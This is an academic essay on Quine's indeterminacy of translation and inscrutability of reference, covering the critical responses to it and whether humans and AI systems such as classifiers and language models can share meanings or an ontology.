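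Quine accepted that simplicity will often favour one manual, as it does here, where the extra velocity serves no purpose. He also accepted that both A and B might require such clumsy translations that the linguist would attribute neither to the physicist. His argument depends on cases where A and B each require some roundabout translations, at different points, and work about equally well. Showing the physicist new data would not then help the linguist choose, because both theories fit all the data. Questioning him would not help either, because the linguist could interpret his answers according to either manual.

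Finally, the argument requires that no further fact decide between the manuals. Quine did not expect brain science to supply such a fact. He thought that every genuine difference between mental states might have its own physical mechanism, but that we can't assume every distinction in everyday talk about beliefs marks a genuine difference. He doubted that it made sense to ask whether the physicist really believed A or B.

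How much of translation is indeterminate depends on how much observation leaves open in physics. Someone who thinks observation leaves open only the most speculative theories has to accept indeterminacy only in translating those. Quine thought observation also leaves open ordinary facts about ordinary objects, and therefore that translations of everyday talk about them are indeterminate too.

Brahm's *On Katz and Indeterminacy of Translation* describes another route to the same conclusion, which the philosopher Edward Becker found in Quine's later work. Suppose a sentence's meaning depends entirely on which experiences would count for or against it. Experiences count for or against theoretical sentences only in groups, so a single theoretical sentence has no meaning of its own, and it makes no sense to say that its translation has the same meaning. This argument doesn't require rival theories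 that fit all the data, but it relies on a theory of meaning that many philosophers reject.

### Chomsky's objection

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected in 1968 that Quine had described only the underdetermination found in every science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chomsky agreed that many theories fit any set of data. But nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees, and he saw no reason to treat translation differently.

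Quine replied that Chomsky had missed a difference between choosing a physical theory and choosing a translation manual. Once physicists adopt a theory, they take its claims about electrons to be true, even though another theory would have fitted the data. But two linguists can both accept theory A, agree about every physical fact, and still disagree about whether to attribute A or B to the foreign physicist. According to Quine, the choice of manual would remain open even if they knew every truth about nature.

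Whether this reply works depends on which facts are relevant to meaning. The linguists agree about everything the physicist is disposed to say, but the facts about nature also include his brain, his education and whatever else caused him to use his words as he does. Quine's argument requires that these facts also leave the choice of translation open. Yoes records a related complaint, that Quine could have treated meanings as physicists treat particles, as things posited because they help explain what we observe. Reducing meaning to behaviour would make indeterminacy unsurprising, but it seems odd for Quine to insist on that reduction when he had criticised other philosophers for trying to reduce theoretical claims to observations.

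Robert Kirk turned this worry into a dilemma in 1986. If matching observation sentences is the only test of a translation, and several manuals pass it, translation is already indeterminate and the argument doesn't need the premise about physics. If there are other tests, the premise about physics doesn't show that rival manuals would pass them. This looks like the argument's weakest point. Rival physical theories make it plausible that a linguist could attribute different beliefs to someone on the same verbal evidence, but they don't show that verbal evidence is all there is.

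Jerrold Katz argued in 1988 that real translators, unlike Quine's linguist, have independent ways to choose between hypotheses. He thought these ways depended on meanings that belong to no particular language. Brahm replies that translators can adopt any rule they like for choosing between translation manuals without showing that such meanings exist. Quine mentions one such rule: prefer short words for conspicuous whole objects and longer expressions for their parts. He thought it a sensible habit for a linguist but denied that it was a law about how people speak.

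### Searle's objection

Quine's thesis applies to our own language as well as to remote ones. *The bifurcation of scientific theories and indeterminacy of translation* (1975) treats it as a general claim about meaning and reference. Two English speakers normally take each other's words at face value, but each could instead use an unusual translation manual that fitted everything the other was disposed to say.

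In 1987, John Searle argued that the indeterminacy of translation is unbelievable because it would also apply to a speaker's own language. There would then be no fact about what she means by her own words, yet she seems to know what she means without watching her own behaviour as a linguist would. Simon Blackburn and Hans-Johann Glock have raised similar objections.

Quine held that evidence about meaning has to be public, because people learn a language from what they can observe others say and do. His followers can add that a speaker who says "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits" has used the word in question, so an unusual translation manual would reinterpret her whole statement. She therefore can't refute the thesis by announcing what she means, but she may still know what she means. Searle thinks a theory of meaning has to explain this knowledge, while Quine does not count it as evidence. Quine's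 rule that only public evidence counts therefore needs its own defence. Learning words in public doesn't obviously provide one, since people also learn the word "pain" in public, and most of us think that someone in pain knows it without observing herself.

### The missing rival manual

Critics also complain that nobody has produced a convincing pair of rival translation manuals for a real language. Quine admitted that this was difficult, because linguists or long tradition had already provided one way of translating each known language, and producing a rival would mean doing all that work again. This explains the lack of examples, but it leaves his indeterminacy thesis without direct support. Bostrom concluded in 1995 that nobody had given a good argument for or against the thesis. He thought that indeterminacy comes in degrees and that the actual degree is probably low.

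Rival translation manuals are easy to produce by cheating. Bostrom imagines a program that translates German into excellent English but puts "It is not the case that" in front of every sentence. The program would be worth a fortune, because an assistant could delete the extra words. If usefulness were enough to make a manual correct, this one would prove Quine's thesis, but only by making it trivial.

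Quine mentions a more serious example from Gilbert Harman, the translation of arithmetic into set theory. There are two well-known ways to define the whole numbers as sets, and both start with the empty set as 0. John von Neumann defined each number as the set of all smaller numbers, so that 5 is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}. Ernst Zermelo defined each number after 0 as the set whose only member is the number before it, so that 5 is {4}. Both definitions preserve ordinary arithmetic, but the sentence "3 is a member of 5" is true under von Neumann's and false under Zermelo's. The example shows how two complete schemes can agree on everything we want to preserve and still disagree about the truth of a further sentence. Its weakness, as Harman recognised, is that "3 is a member of 5" makes no sense in ordinary arithmetic, so neither scheme misrepresents anything people say about numbers.

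Any search for better examples also needs a standard for when a translation manual fits the evidence. Quine lets the linguist favour manuals that give speakers sensible beliefs and a grammar children could learn, but he says there is no exact way to weigh these two considerations against each other. Bostrom complains that this makes Quine's thesis vague. The more psychological evidence we count, the fewer manuals will fit it.

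### Can compositional meaning settle it?

A language is compositional if the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Werning, in *Compositionality, Context, Categories and the Indeterminacy of Translation*, argues that compositionality removes much of the indeterminacy, even if we accept Quine's starting point. He assumes that the meaning of an observation sentence is its stimulus meaning. He then uses a theorem by the logician Wilfrid Hodges to extend this assignment of meanings to every expression that occurs in an observation sentence.

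Kupffer (2008), in *An Unintentional Defense of the Indeterminacy of Meaning*, illustrates the theorem with a bowl containing an apple and a pear. A tiny language has two names, a and b, and two predicates, P and Q. The sentences Pa and Pb both mean the apple, and Qa and Qb both mean the pear. Swapping a and b never changes which fruit a sentence means, but swapping P and Q always does. If two expressions are synonymous exactly when swapping them never changes the meaning of a sentence, then a and b are synonymous, P and Q are not, and the meanings of the sentences fully determine which words are synonymous.

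Kupffer objects that observation sentences are only some of a language's sentences. Suppose the four sentences about fruit are the observation sentences, and the language also has two theoretical ones, Ra and Rb, that differ in meaning. Then a and b are not synonymous after all, although no observation sentence distinguishes them. Quine's problem was about the theoretical sentences, and the theorem can't use their meanings before a linguist has established them.

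Even where the theorem applies, it determines only which expressions have the same meaning, not what they mean. We could use pieces of fruit as the meanings of words, as long as synonyms got the same piece and other words got different ones. Werning also relies on compositionality to extend his result to new sentences made from the same words. But his version of the principle guarantees only that replacing words with synonyms preserves a sentence's meaning, and Kupffer points out that this doesn't fix the meanings of the new sentences.

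Kupffer then turns Werning's method into an argument for Quine. "Bachelors are unmarried men" and "Bachelors are bachelors" are not observation sentences. If the meanings of observation sentences are the only facts about meaning, we can consistently treat the two as synonymous or as different in meaning. Kupffer's criticisms of Werning are convincing, but his positive argument is less so, because it assumes that there are no other facts about meaning, which Chomsky and Searle deny. It also establishes less than Quine claimed, because both sentences about bachelors are true, whereas under Quine's rival manuals a speaker's sentence could be true on one translation and false on the other.

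### Translation without one correct manual

Even if Quine is right, translation can succeed. People who use a good manual can trade, argue and work together, and they have practical reasons to prefer it to an odder one. Translators can also still make mistakes, such as translating "Gavagai" as "Owl" when owls don't prompt speakers to assent to "Gavagai".

We would have to give up the idea that any two languages have one correct translation manual, which good translators gradually approach. Whether two sentences in different languages have the same meaning would depend on which manual we were using. Success in conversation would not show that a manual was the only correct one, because rival manuals would have worked too. Translators would also have to keep to one manual, since switching between two could make a consistent speaker seem to contradict themselves.

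### Speakers who are not human

Quine's definitions don't require the speaker to be human. He ignored how a speaker's nerves are wired because he was interested in the public use of language. Kupffer points out that a being with computer chips instead of neurons could have the same stimulus meanings as we do. A linguist could show a rabbit to a robot with a camera and a voice, ask "Gavagai?", and proceed as before. If the argument above works for a foreign physicist, it also works for the robot.

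A language model that receives only text is harder to translate, because the linguist can't show it a rabbit and so can't begin by matching its observation sentences to her own. If the model writes English, she will probably take its words at face value, as she does with her neighbours. Quine thought we were right to do this with other people until they say something so startlingly false that a difference in language seems more likely than a silly mistake.

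But when the linguist translates other people, she also relies on their similarities to her. She takes "Gavagai" to refer to whole rabbits partly because she expects other people to have a short word for whole animals, as she does. If a machine has no body and learnt its words differently, she has less reason to expect this of it. Quine's argument would apply to machines as much as to people, but some of our practical reasons for preferring one translation manual to another would be weaker.

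## Whether words pick out definite things

A linguist can match the sentence "Gavagai" with the sentence "Rabbit" and still not know which objects the word "gavagai" is true of. Speakers might use it for whole rabbits, for rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life, or for undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear that is still on the rabbit. Whenever one of these is present, so are the other two, so speakers would assent to "Gavagai" on the same occasions whichever they meant. Quine concluded that no fact settles which objects a speaker's words pick out, a thesis philosophers call the inscrutability of reference. If he was right, a person and a machine could agree on every sentence, and there could still be no fact about whether they were talking about the same things.

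### Rabbits, stages and parts

Quine explained in *Word and Object* that pointing doesn't help establish what "gavagai" names, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at one of its stages and at some of its parts. Two odder candidates are just as hard to rule out: the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits, and rabbithood, an abstract property present wherever a rabbit is.

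The linguist might do better by asking about identity. Suppose she points at a rabbit, points at it again a minute later, and asks whether this is the same gavagai. The speaker says yes, which seems to rule out rabbit stages, because she pointed at a different stage each time. She then touches the rabbit's ear and its foot and asks the same question. Another "yes" seems to rule out rabbit parts, because she touched two different parts.

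But the linguist had to ask these questions in the speaker's language, so she must already have decided which of his words means "same". A course handout, *Ontological relativity* (2018), uses Turkish to illustrate the problem. The Turkish word for rabbit is "tavşan", and the usual word for "same" is "aynı". A linguist who knew no Turkish could instead take "aynı" to mean "is a stage of the same animal as", and then a speaker's yes would be consistent with "tavşan" referring to rabbit stages.

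Counting raises the same difficulty. A speaker who sees one rabbit will say there is one gavagai, although the rabbit has many parts. But the linguist can still take "gavagai" to mean "rabbit part" if she changes how she translates his number words and plurals.

| What "gavagai" is true of | What "the same gavagai" means | What "two gavagai" means |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbits | The same rabbit | Two rabbits |
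| Rabbit stages | Stages of the same rabbit | Stages of two rabbits |
| Undetached rabbit parts | Parts of the same rabbit | Parts of two rabbits |

Each row makes all the speaker's answers true. Quine argued that articles, pronouns, plurals and the word for "same" depend on one another, so the linguist has to translate them together. The linguist's evidence bears on all these translations together, never on "gavagai" alone. But the adjustments also have to work for "the same river" and "two moons", and three rows about rabbits don't show that they would.

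### Swapping every object at once

Quine had a stronger argument, which uses a single rule to change the reference of every word at once. In *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), he calls this rule a proxy function. It assigns each object a stand-in, and no two objects share the same one.

In one example, the world contains only a white rabbit named Peter, a white cat named Tabitha, and a brown dog named Fido, who is chasing Tabitha. The rule replaces the rabbit with the cat, the cat with the dog, and the dog with the rabbit.

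| Expression | What it usually applies to | What it applies to after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| "Peter" | The rabbit | The cat |
| "Tabitha" | The cat | The dog |
| "Fido" | The dog | The rabbit |
| "is a rabbit" | The rabbit | The cat |
| "is white" | The rabbit and the cat | The cat and the dog |
| "chases" | The dog and the cat, in that order | The rabbit and the dog, in that order |

"Fido chases Tabitha" is true on the usual interpretation because the dog chases the cat. After the swap, "Fido" refers to the rabbit, "Tabitha" refers to the dog, and "chases" is true of the rabbit and the dog in that order, so the sentence is still true. "Fido is white" is false before the swap because the dog isn't white, and false afterwards because "Fido" refers to the rabbit, which "is white" no longer applies to. "Some rabbit is white" is true both times, first because of the rabbit and then because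 of the cat.

Under the second interpretation, "is white" means "is the proxy of a white thing". The dog is the proxy of the white cat, so the phrase applies to the dog without implying that the dog is white.

This works for any objects and any sentences in standard logic. A name now refers to the proxy of its old object, and a predicate is now true of the proxies of the things it used to be true of, so a sentence combining the two keeps its truth value. Identity sentences keep theirs because different objects have different proxies. Sentences with "some" and "all" keep theirs because the proxies make up the new domain, and each proxy satisfies a predicate exactly when the original object did.

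In Quine's own example, "Tabitha" refers to the universe apart from the cat. "Is white" is then true of the universe minus any white thing, so "Tabitha is white" is true as before. Alternatively, "Tabitha" could refer to the set whose only member is the cat. People would still say "There's a rabbit" when they saw the same things, because they learnt to connect the whole sentence with those sights. Quine concluded that the evidence for a theory depends on how its sentences connect to our senses and, logically, to one another. The objects serve only as "neutral nodes" in this structure.

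The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem in logic allows an even more drastic change. In a version due to David Hilbert and Paul Bernays, it applies to any theory in standard logic that has finitely many axioms and no names. If the theory is true, we can reinterpret its predicates so that it stays true with only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on as its objects. This reinterpretation doesn't pair each old object with its own number, since some infinite collections, such as the irrational numbers, are too large for that. Quine thought nobody could have developed science under this interpretation, because its numbers don't correspond one by one to the objects people posited along the way. He also called replacing bodies with proxies "gratuitous" and claimed only that we could do it.

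### Commitments relative to a translation

In 1948, Quine held that a theory is committed to the objects that the values of its variables must include. But proxy functions let the variables in the same sentences take animals, sets or most of the universe as values. Greimann (2021), in *Ontological Indifference of Theories and Semantic Primacy of Sentences*, traces how Quine revised his view. In 1964, Quine used proxy functions to reduce one kind of object to another, as mathematicians do when they define numbers as sets. In his 1968 lecture "Ontological Relativity", he went further and denied any objective difference between stating which objects a theory is about and reducing them to others.

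A theory's commitments are then relative to a translation. If we translate "Fido is a dog" word for word, the values of the theory's variables must include a dog. If we translate it as "The space-time region of Fido is the space-time region of a dog", then according to Quine they need only include regions. We would need a further language to say what the words of this translation refer to. In practice, Quine thought, we stop at our own language and take its words at face value, so that in English "rabbit" denotes rabbits.

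By 1981, Quine held that the choice of objects makes no difference to the evidence for any scientific theory. He still remained a realist about physical bodies, and he said it was confused to regard all the alternative ontologies as true. Greimann reconciles these claims by reading Quine as saying that we can always reformulate a theory so that different objects must exist for it to be true. For example, a theory as it stands may require dogs to exist, but on this reading we could replace it with one that doesn't.

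Greimann then argues that Quine's reformulations don't achieve this. A region of space-time is the region of a dog only if there is a dog in it. Quine could treat "is a dog-region" as a simple predicate, so that no variable has a dog as its value, but the sentence would still be false in a world without dogs. This seems right, and it undermines the claim that proxies let us do without the original objects. But it doesn't restore definite reference. The rabbit, the cat and the dog exist under both interpretations in the first example, and the truth of the sentences still gives us no reason to prefer one interpretation to the other.

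If commitments are relative to a translation, so is whether two speakers share an ontology. In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine also mentions languages so unlike ours that any translation of "there is" would be far-fetched. He thought we would then be wrong to attribute any ontology to the speakers, even an unknown one, because we would be projecting our own category onto them.

### How predicates combine

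In 1975, the philosopher Gareth Evans objected that the way predicates combine helps show what they are true of. Suppose a brown rabbit with a white tail runs past. If "gavagai" is true of rabbit parts, then the tail is a white gavagai, and speakers should assent when the linguist asks about a "white gavagai". If they instead assent only when most of a rabbit is white, they seem to be talking about whole rabbits.

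A defender of the other reading can translate the speakers' word for "white" as "part of a white animal". But the same speakers also call a brown animal's white tail "white", so the word needs a second translation when it is used with "tail". Evans wanted an account of meaning to explain how speakers understand new combinations of familiar words. A translation that needs a separate rule for each combination explains this badly, even if it gets every case right.

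Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, names Evans and Jerry Fodor as the main sources of supposed counterexamples to Quine's claim, and Crispin Wright as one of the philosophers who have suggested patches. One of Fodor's objections, about rabbit stages, is that nothing is both a rabbit and a rabbit's ear, whereas a slice of time that includes the rabbit generally includes its ear. This is less persuasive than Evans's objection, because a momentary ear is part of a momentary rabbit but isn't itself a momentary rabbit, so a linguist can distinguish the two.

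Evans's objection makes rabbit parts look like a poor interpretation, but it doesn't affect proxy functions. After the swap above, "white rabbit" applies only to the cat, which is the proxy of the only white rabbit. Because one rule reinterprets every word, all the combinations work without special adjustments.

### Causes and natural properties

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that what many words refer to depends on the words' causal history. Suppose someone names a cat "Tabitha" and other people learn the name from that person. When they use the name, they refer to that cat because their use traces back to the naming. This gives a reason to reject many proxies. For example, a set has no effects, so nobody's use of "Tabitha" can be caused by the set whose only member is the cat.

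A follower of Quine can reply that a proxy function reinterprets the predicate "causes" along with all the others. Defenders of the causal account answer that the name refers to the cat because of causation itself, whatever anyone means by "causes". This answer is convincing if causal history is one of the facts that determine meaning, but Quine counted only public behaviour. Donald Davidson suggested to him in 1986 that a linguist should match sentences by the nearest shared cause of both speakers' behaviour, such as the rabbit. Quine preferred to locate the stimulus at the nerve endings, because he wanted to study how evidence gets from the senses to science.

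Causal history is less useful for separating rabbits from their stages and parts. When someone names a rabbit, she sees light that comes from its front over a short period, so a stage of the rabbit and a part of its surface cause what she sees as much as the rabbit does. To explain why she named the rabbit rather than a stage or part of it, we have to say what she intended or what kind of thing she had in mind, and a follower of Quine will ask what determines that.

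In the 1980s, David Lewis proposed that the world itself makes some interpretations better than others. He was replying to an argument of Putnam's that resembles the one from proxy functions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses his view under the name "reference magnetism". Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that share them really resemble one another. If several interpretations fit how people use their words, the better one assigns the words more natural properties. Cats, for example, have a great deal in common that stones lack, but the universe minus one cat is hardly more like the universe minus another cat than it is like the universe minus a stone.

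Lewis's proposal rules out Quine's strangest example without relying on anything hidden in the speaker's head, but it requires an objective ranking of properties and a reason why meaning should follow it. It also doesn't obviously favour rabbits over rabbit stages, because the stages resemble one another about as closely as rabbits do. Lewis himself thought that lasting objects consist of stages. Still, if he was right about naturalness, the ranking would be the same for humans and machines. When both use a word in nearly the same way, it could refer to the same natural kind for both, even if they work very differently inside. The wolf classifier's label still wouldn't refer to wolves, because snow fits its use of the label much better.

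### What children take a new word to mean

Psychologists have tested whether children assume that a new word names a whole object. In studies published in 1988, Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel showed three- to five-year-olds an object with a noticeable part, introduced a new word, and asked whether it meant the whole object or just the part. Children usually chose the whole object if they had no word for it, but were more likely to choose the part if they already had one.

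In 1991, Nancy Soja, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke tested Quine's idea that children learn to distinguish objects from stuff by learning the grammar that distinguishes "a cup" from "some water". They showed two-year-olds an unfamiliar solid object and gave it a made-up name. The children then had to choose whether the name also applied to an object of the same shape in a different material or to several pieces of the original material. They tended to choose the object of the same shape. When the researchers named a soft substance instead, such as a cream, the children tended to apply the name to the same substance, whatever its shape and however many piles it was in. Whether a child had learnt the grammar made no difference, which is evidence against Quine's idea.

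The children's choices aren't evidence about which objects their words refer to, at least by Quine's standards. A child who took the new word to apply to stages of an object would have made the same choices as one who took it to apply to the lasting object. So would a child whose words all referred to proxies. An experiment can test whether a child applies a word to a whole object or to a part that the researcher offers as an alternative, but it can't distinguish between interpretations that predict the same answer to every question.

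Quine accepted that people are born with a tendency to divide the world into bodies. He thought habits like this explain why linguists choose one translation manual over another, but he denied that they make the chosen manual the true one. His critics can reply that a habit the whole community shares is the kind of fact that could give a word its meaning. If every child who hears "rabbit" takes it to apply to whole animals, it seems strange to exclude this from the facts about English. But to describe the habit, we have to say that children pick out whole animals rather than stages of animals, and Quine would say that we have again used our own words to decide what theirs refer to.

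Machines don't always share children's preference for shape. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and image classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for a standard network trained on ordinary photographs. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues reported 87 per cent for a much larger network in 2023, so a machine can come close to the human preference. These tests used categories the networks had already learnt, so they don't show whether a system would interpret a new word as the name of a whole object.

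### Why a classifier says "cat"

In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2024, published in English in March 2026), Demichelis compares an image classifier in training to Quine's linguist. The classifier receives labeled pictures and has to learn what each label applies to. His examples include the wolf classifier and a system that added a human arm whenever someone asked it for a picture of a dumbbell, because an arm was holding every dumbbell in its training photographs.

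Demichelis also draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that no set of rules can fully determine how to use a word, because people would need further rules to apply them. We learn words through examples of their use, and engineers turned to neural networks because they couldn't write down rules for recognising things like cats. Demichelis therefore thinks that asking why a system calls one thing a "cat" and another a "dog" "seems doomed to failure". He still recommends partial interpretations, such as estimates of how much each part of an image contributed to the result, and thinks we have a moral duty to look for them when a system may discriminate against people.

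Demichelis's argument, which he doesn't test by experiment, is persuasive against the idea that a network contains a short and exact definition of "cat". But his examples don't involve inscrutability in Quine's sense. The wolf classifier and the system that added arms to dumbbells both lacked evidence, and pictures of dumbbells on a rack would have helped the second. Engineers can also trace every calculation that led to a label. Demichelis is right that this may not amount to understanding, but many useful questions still have answers, such as whether the system would still label a picture "cat" if the whiskers were missing.

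Quine's question is whether the label "cat" refers to cats, stages of cats or undetached parts of cats. A classifier that sorts single photographs has no plurals and no word for "same", so it lacks the devices a linguist would use to raise this question. Its label is more like the one-word sentence "Cat", said when a cat is in view. We can find out when the classifier produces the label without assuming that the label refers to anything. A language model that writes about "the same cat" and "two cats" does use these devices, and proxy functions apply to its words as they do to ours.

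## Arguments that humans and AI systems cannot share an ontology

If Quine is right, whether a person and a machine share an ontology depends on how we translate their words. Other philosophers have given reasons to doubt that any translation would be good enough. One argument starts from the way words depend on one another for their meanings, another from categories that cut across each other, and a third from the bodies and activities that people have in common. Philosophers developed all three with people in mind, so we can ask whether each would also imply that two people can't share an ontology. We also have to ask whether each would show that people and machines can share nothing, that they can't share everything, or only that using the same words doesn't guarantee that they share anything.

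### The argument from holism

Meaning holism is the view that the meanings of all the words in a language depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) illustrates this with the word "squirrel". Someone who knows the word will infer that squirrels are animals, and she connects "animal" with "koala" and "koala" with "Australia". If what she means by a word depends on the inferences she makes with it, then what she means by "squirrel" depends indirectly on what she means by "Australia", and eventually on what she means by every other word she uses.

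We can apply this to AI as follows:

1. What a speaker means by a word depends on all of the word's connections with the speaker's other words.
2. Any difference in those connections makes a difference to what the word means.
3. No person and AI system have all the same connections among their words.
4. So no person and AI system mean the same thing by any word.

The third premise is hard to deny. The text used to train a language model contains more words than any one person knows, and everyone has beliefs about their own kitchen that no model has.

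Holists usually defend the first premise by attacking the alternatives. Atomists think each word gets its meaning independently of other words, for instance from what causes people to use it. This is more plausible for "cat" than for "unless" or "quickly". Molecularists think a word's meaning depends on a few other words, as "kill" depends on "cause" and "die". They must then separate the connections that are part of a word's meaning from those that merely reflect people's beliefs, and Quine argued in 1951 that nobody could do this in a principled way. Many philosophers are now more hopeful but still disagree about how to do it.

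Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) point out in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* that language models are a natural example of a holistic system. The simplest kind of model represents each word by a list of how often it occurs near other words. In their toy example, "dog" occurs 50 times near "paws", 77 near "bark" and 3 near "wing". The counts are 48, 4 and 2 for "cat", and 0, 10 and 47 for "bird". If we treat each list as an arrow in three-dimensional space, we can measure how similar two words are by the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine is about 0.61 for "dog" and "cat", but only 0.06 for "bird" and "cat". Large language models learn their numbers by predicting text and adjust them to the context, but they still represent each word through its relations to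 others. Grindrod and colleagues leave open whether these relations determine a word's meaning or merely reflect it.

### What holism implies about people

In their 1992 book on holism, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that the same reasoning would stop any two people from sharing a meaning. No two people have all the same beliefs, so no two would mean the same thing by any word. They could understand each other only if they already agreed about everything, and then they would have nothing to tell each other. They couldn't disagree either, because if one said that dogs are good pets and the other denied it, they would mean different things by "dog". Even learning that the Seattle zoo has four elephants would change what someone meant by "elephant".

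Fodor and Lepore treated these consequences as reasons to reject holism. Someone who accepts them can still conclude that people and machines share no meanings, but must then say that people share no meanings with each other either. The argument as stated therefore proves too much, and most holists would give up the second premise.

That premise doesn't follow from the first, because a word's meaning could depend on all its connections without changing whenever one of them does. Similarly, a student's grade may depend on all her exam answers, yet another student can give different answers and get the same grade. Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, uses the term "moderate holist" for someone who accepts that meaning depends on all these connections but denies that it changes with each of them.

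Holists disagree about what keeps meanings stable. Akeel Bilgrami argues that only some beliefs matter in a given conversation. When a host offers a guest sugar for her coffee, it matters that both think sugar is sweet, but their other beliefs about sugar are irrelevant. Robert Brandom bases meaning on the inferences a community endorses, or those its members ought to make, rather than the ones each person actually makes. Others say communication requires only similar meanings. Eric Lormand suggests that each word has many meanings at once, so speakers can share some of them. Margolis and Laurence reply that these many meanings would be unstable for much the same reason as a single one.

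Another response divides a word's meaning into its role in someone's thinking and what it refers to. A child and a botanist make very different inferences about oaks, but they may both refer to oaks. If both believe that there are oaks, both have oaks in their ontologies, whatever else they disagree about. Fodor and Lepore asked what would make the two parts of meaning correspond. If they are independent, it is unclear why a word couldn't have the same role in someone's thinking as "water" but refer to the number four.

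Grindrod and colleagues tested how far a change in one part of a language spreads. They built a model from word counts in Gertrude Stein's *The Making of Americans*, a novel of about 522,000 words, and then rebuilt it after adding a Hemingway story of just under 1,500 words set in a café. Stein uses "glass" only twice. The words closest to it included "chandeliers" and "prisms" in the first model, and "saucer", "waiter" and "table" in the second. "Know", which Stein uses 1,405 times, kept the same nine closest words in the same order, although its similarity scores changed slightly. A larger model, based on about 143 million words of Wikipedia, gave similar results when the researchers added 21 million words of philosophy. The words closest to "atomism" changed noticeably, while those closest to "can" hardly changed.

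These tests compare small models with enlarged versions of themselves, so they don't show how closely any model's meanings match a person's. But they count against the second premise if we identify a word's meaning with its closest neighbours, as Grindrod and colleagues propose. Everything in such a model is connected, but most words can keep their neighbours when something else changes. Without the second premise, holism shows only that using the same word doesn't guarantee the same meaning, which is true of people as well.

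### Holism in formal ontologies

Strict holism would be a practical problem for engineers who write ontologies for computers to share, because adding one term would change the meaning of every other term. In *Meaning Holism and Indeterminacy of Reference in Ontologies*, Barton, Fabry and Ethier (2025) argue that the problem is smaller. They distinguish statements that are true by definition from statements that report facts about the world. On their account, the meaning of a term for a class consists of the conditions that, according to the definitional statements, something must meet to belong to the class, excluding any that are logically redundant.

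Suppose an ontology states that every squirrel is an animal. An engineer can add that every koala is an animal, or that every black squirrel is a squirrel, without placing any new condition on being a squirrel, so "squirrel" keeps its meaning even though the ontology now contains more connections.

Other additions do change the meaning of related terms. If the ontology defines a "VH" as a vertebrate with a heart, and someone adds that all vertebrates are animals, then a VH has to be an animal too. Adding that two classes have no members in common changes the meaning of both terms, because belonging to one now rules out belonging to the other. Barton and colleagues therefore advise engineers not to alter the meaning of terms that others may already be using. Engineers can instead introduce a new term or suggest a change to the original author.

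This solution depends on the distinction that Quine rejected, between statements true by definition and other true statements. Barton and colleagues let the creator of an ontology decide which statements are true by definition. This is reasonable for a document that somebody writes, but a language model doesn't come with statements labeled this way. Its training text includes "squirrels are mammals" and "squirrels raid bird feeders", and nobody has marked either as part of the meaning of "squirrel".

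Two systems could use identical definitions and still refer to different things. Barton and colleagues give the example of an ontology that defines a chair as something with a chair function, and a chair function as a function that belongs to a chair. Both definitions would still hold if "chair" referred to tables. Definitions in ordinary English help to exclude such readings, but if Quine is right, the English words could be reinterpreted too.

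### The argument from mismatched kinds

Kuhn's argument concerns small groups of words rather than whole languages. One of his examples comes from the eighteenth century, when many chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston. They thought that charcoal was rich in phlogiston and gave it off as it burned. They also thought that a metal lost its phlogiston when heated in air, leaving a powder called a calx, and that heating the calx with charcoal restored the phlogiston. When Joseph Priestley produced a gas in which candles burned unusually brightly, he called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it contained little phlogiston and could absorb a lot. Antoine Lavoisier called it oxygen and held that things combine with it when they burn.

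The word "phlogiston" needs a translation even though no such substance exists. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* points out that chemists connected phlogiston in detail with what they observed and did in the laboratory. Lavoisier's own theory relied on a fluid of heat, caloric, that was just as hypothetical.

In 1978, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that modern chemists can work out what the old terms referred to in each context. "Dephlogisticated air" sometimes referred to oxygen and sometimes to air with extra oxygen. "Phlogiston" sometimes referred to hydrogen and sometimes to nothing. Kuhn replied in a 1983 paper, *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, restating his claim that the terms of an old theory cannot all be defined in the vocabulary of a new one. He agreed that historians have to work out what the old terms referred to, but he didn't think the result was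 a translation. If we replace "phlogiston" with "hydrogen" in one sentence and leave a gap in another, a reader can no longer see why Priestley thought the two sentences were about the same substance. Chemists also learned "phlogiston" together with other terms, such as "element" and "principle", whose meanings have since changed.

Kuhn later explained such failures by a principle that kinds may not overlap unless one includes the other. Every dog is a mammal, for example, but nothing is both a dog and a cat. His reason, quoted in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference* (McDowell, 2025), is that terms for kinds carry expectations about how members behave, so anything that belonged to two overlapping kinds would be subject to two incompatible laws. A speaker therefore can't simply add a foreign kind to her vocabulary if it overlaps with one she already has. The principle is plausible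 only for competing kinds. "Horse" and "female" overlap harmlessly because one classifies an animal by species and the other by sex.

"Water" is an example of a term whose competing kinds changed. In 1750, according to Kuhn, chemists still distinguished substances mainly by whether they were solid, liquid or gas, and they considered being liquid essential to water. The modern kind H₂O also includes ice and steam. Kuhn acknowledged that a modern chemist can pick out what people in 1750 called water with the description "liquid H₂O". But this description combines a chemical kind with a physical state, and chemists only began to separate the two in the 1780s.

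Applied to AI, the argument is:

1. Speakers learn the names of competing kinds in groups, and what each name means depends on the rest of its group.
2. If two groups of kinds cut across each other, no single vocabulary can use both, so some statements in one have no exact translation into the other.
3. Some of an AI system's kinds cut across human kinds in this way.
4. So some of what the system represents has no exact translation into human vocabulary.

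Howard Sankey objects to the conclusion Kuhn drew from the second premise. He argues that theories can sort things into different kinds and still refer to the same things, so we can compare their claims. For example, Priestley and Lavoisier could disagree about whether a piece of burning charcoal was losing phlogiston or combining with oxygen, even though neither could translate all of the other's chemistry. This is a good reply to the claim that incommensurable theories can't conflict, but it doesn't provide the missing translations. McDowell notes that Kuhn saw value in the idea that reference can stay the same while theories change, and that Kuhn didn't think it ruled out incommensurability.

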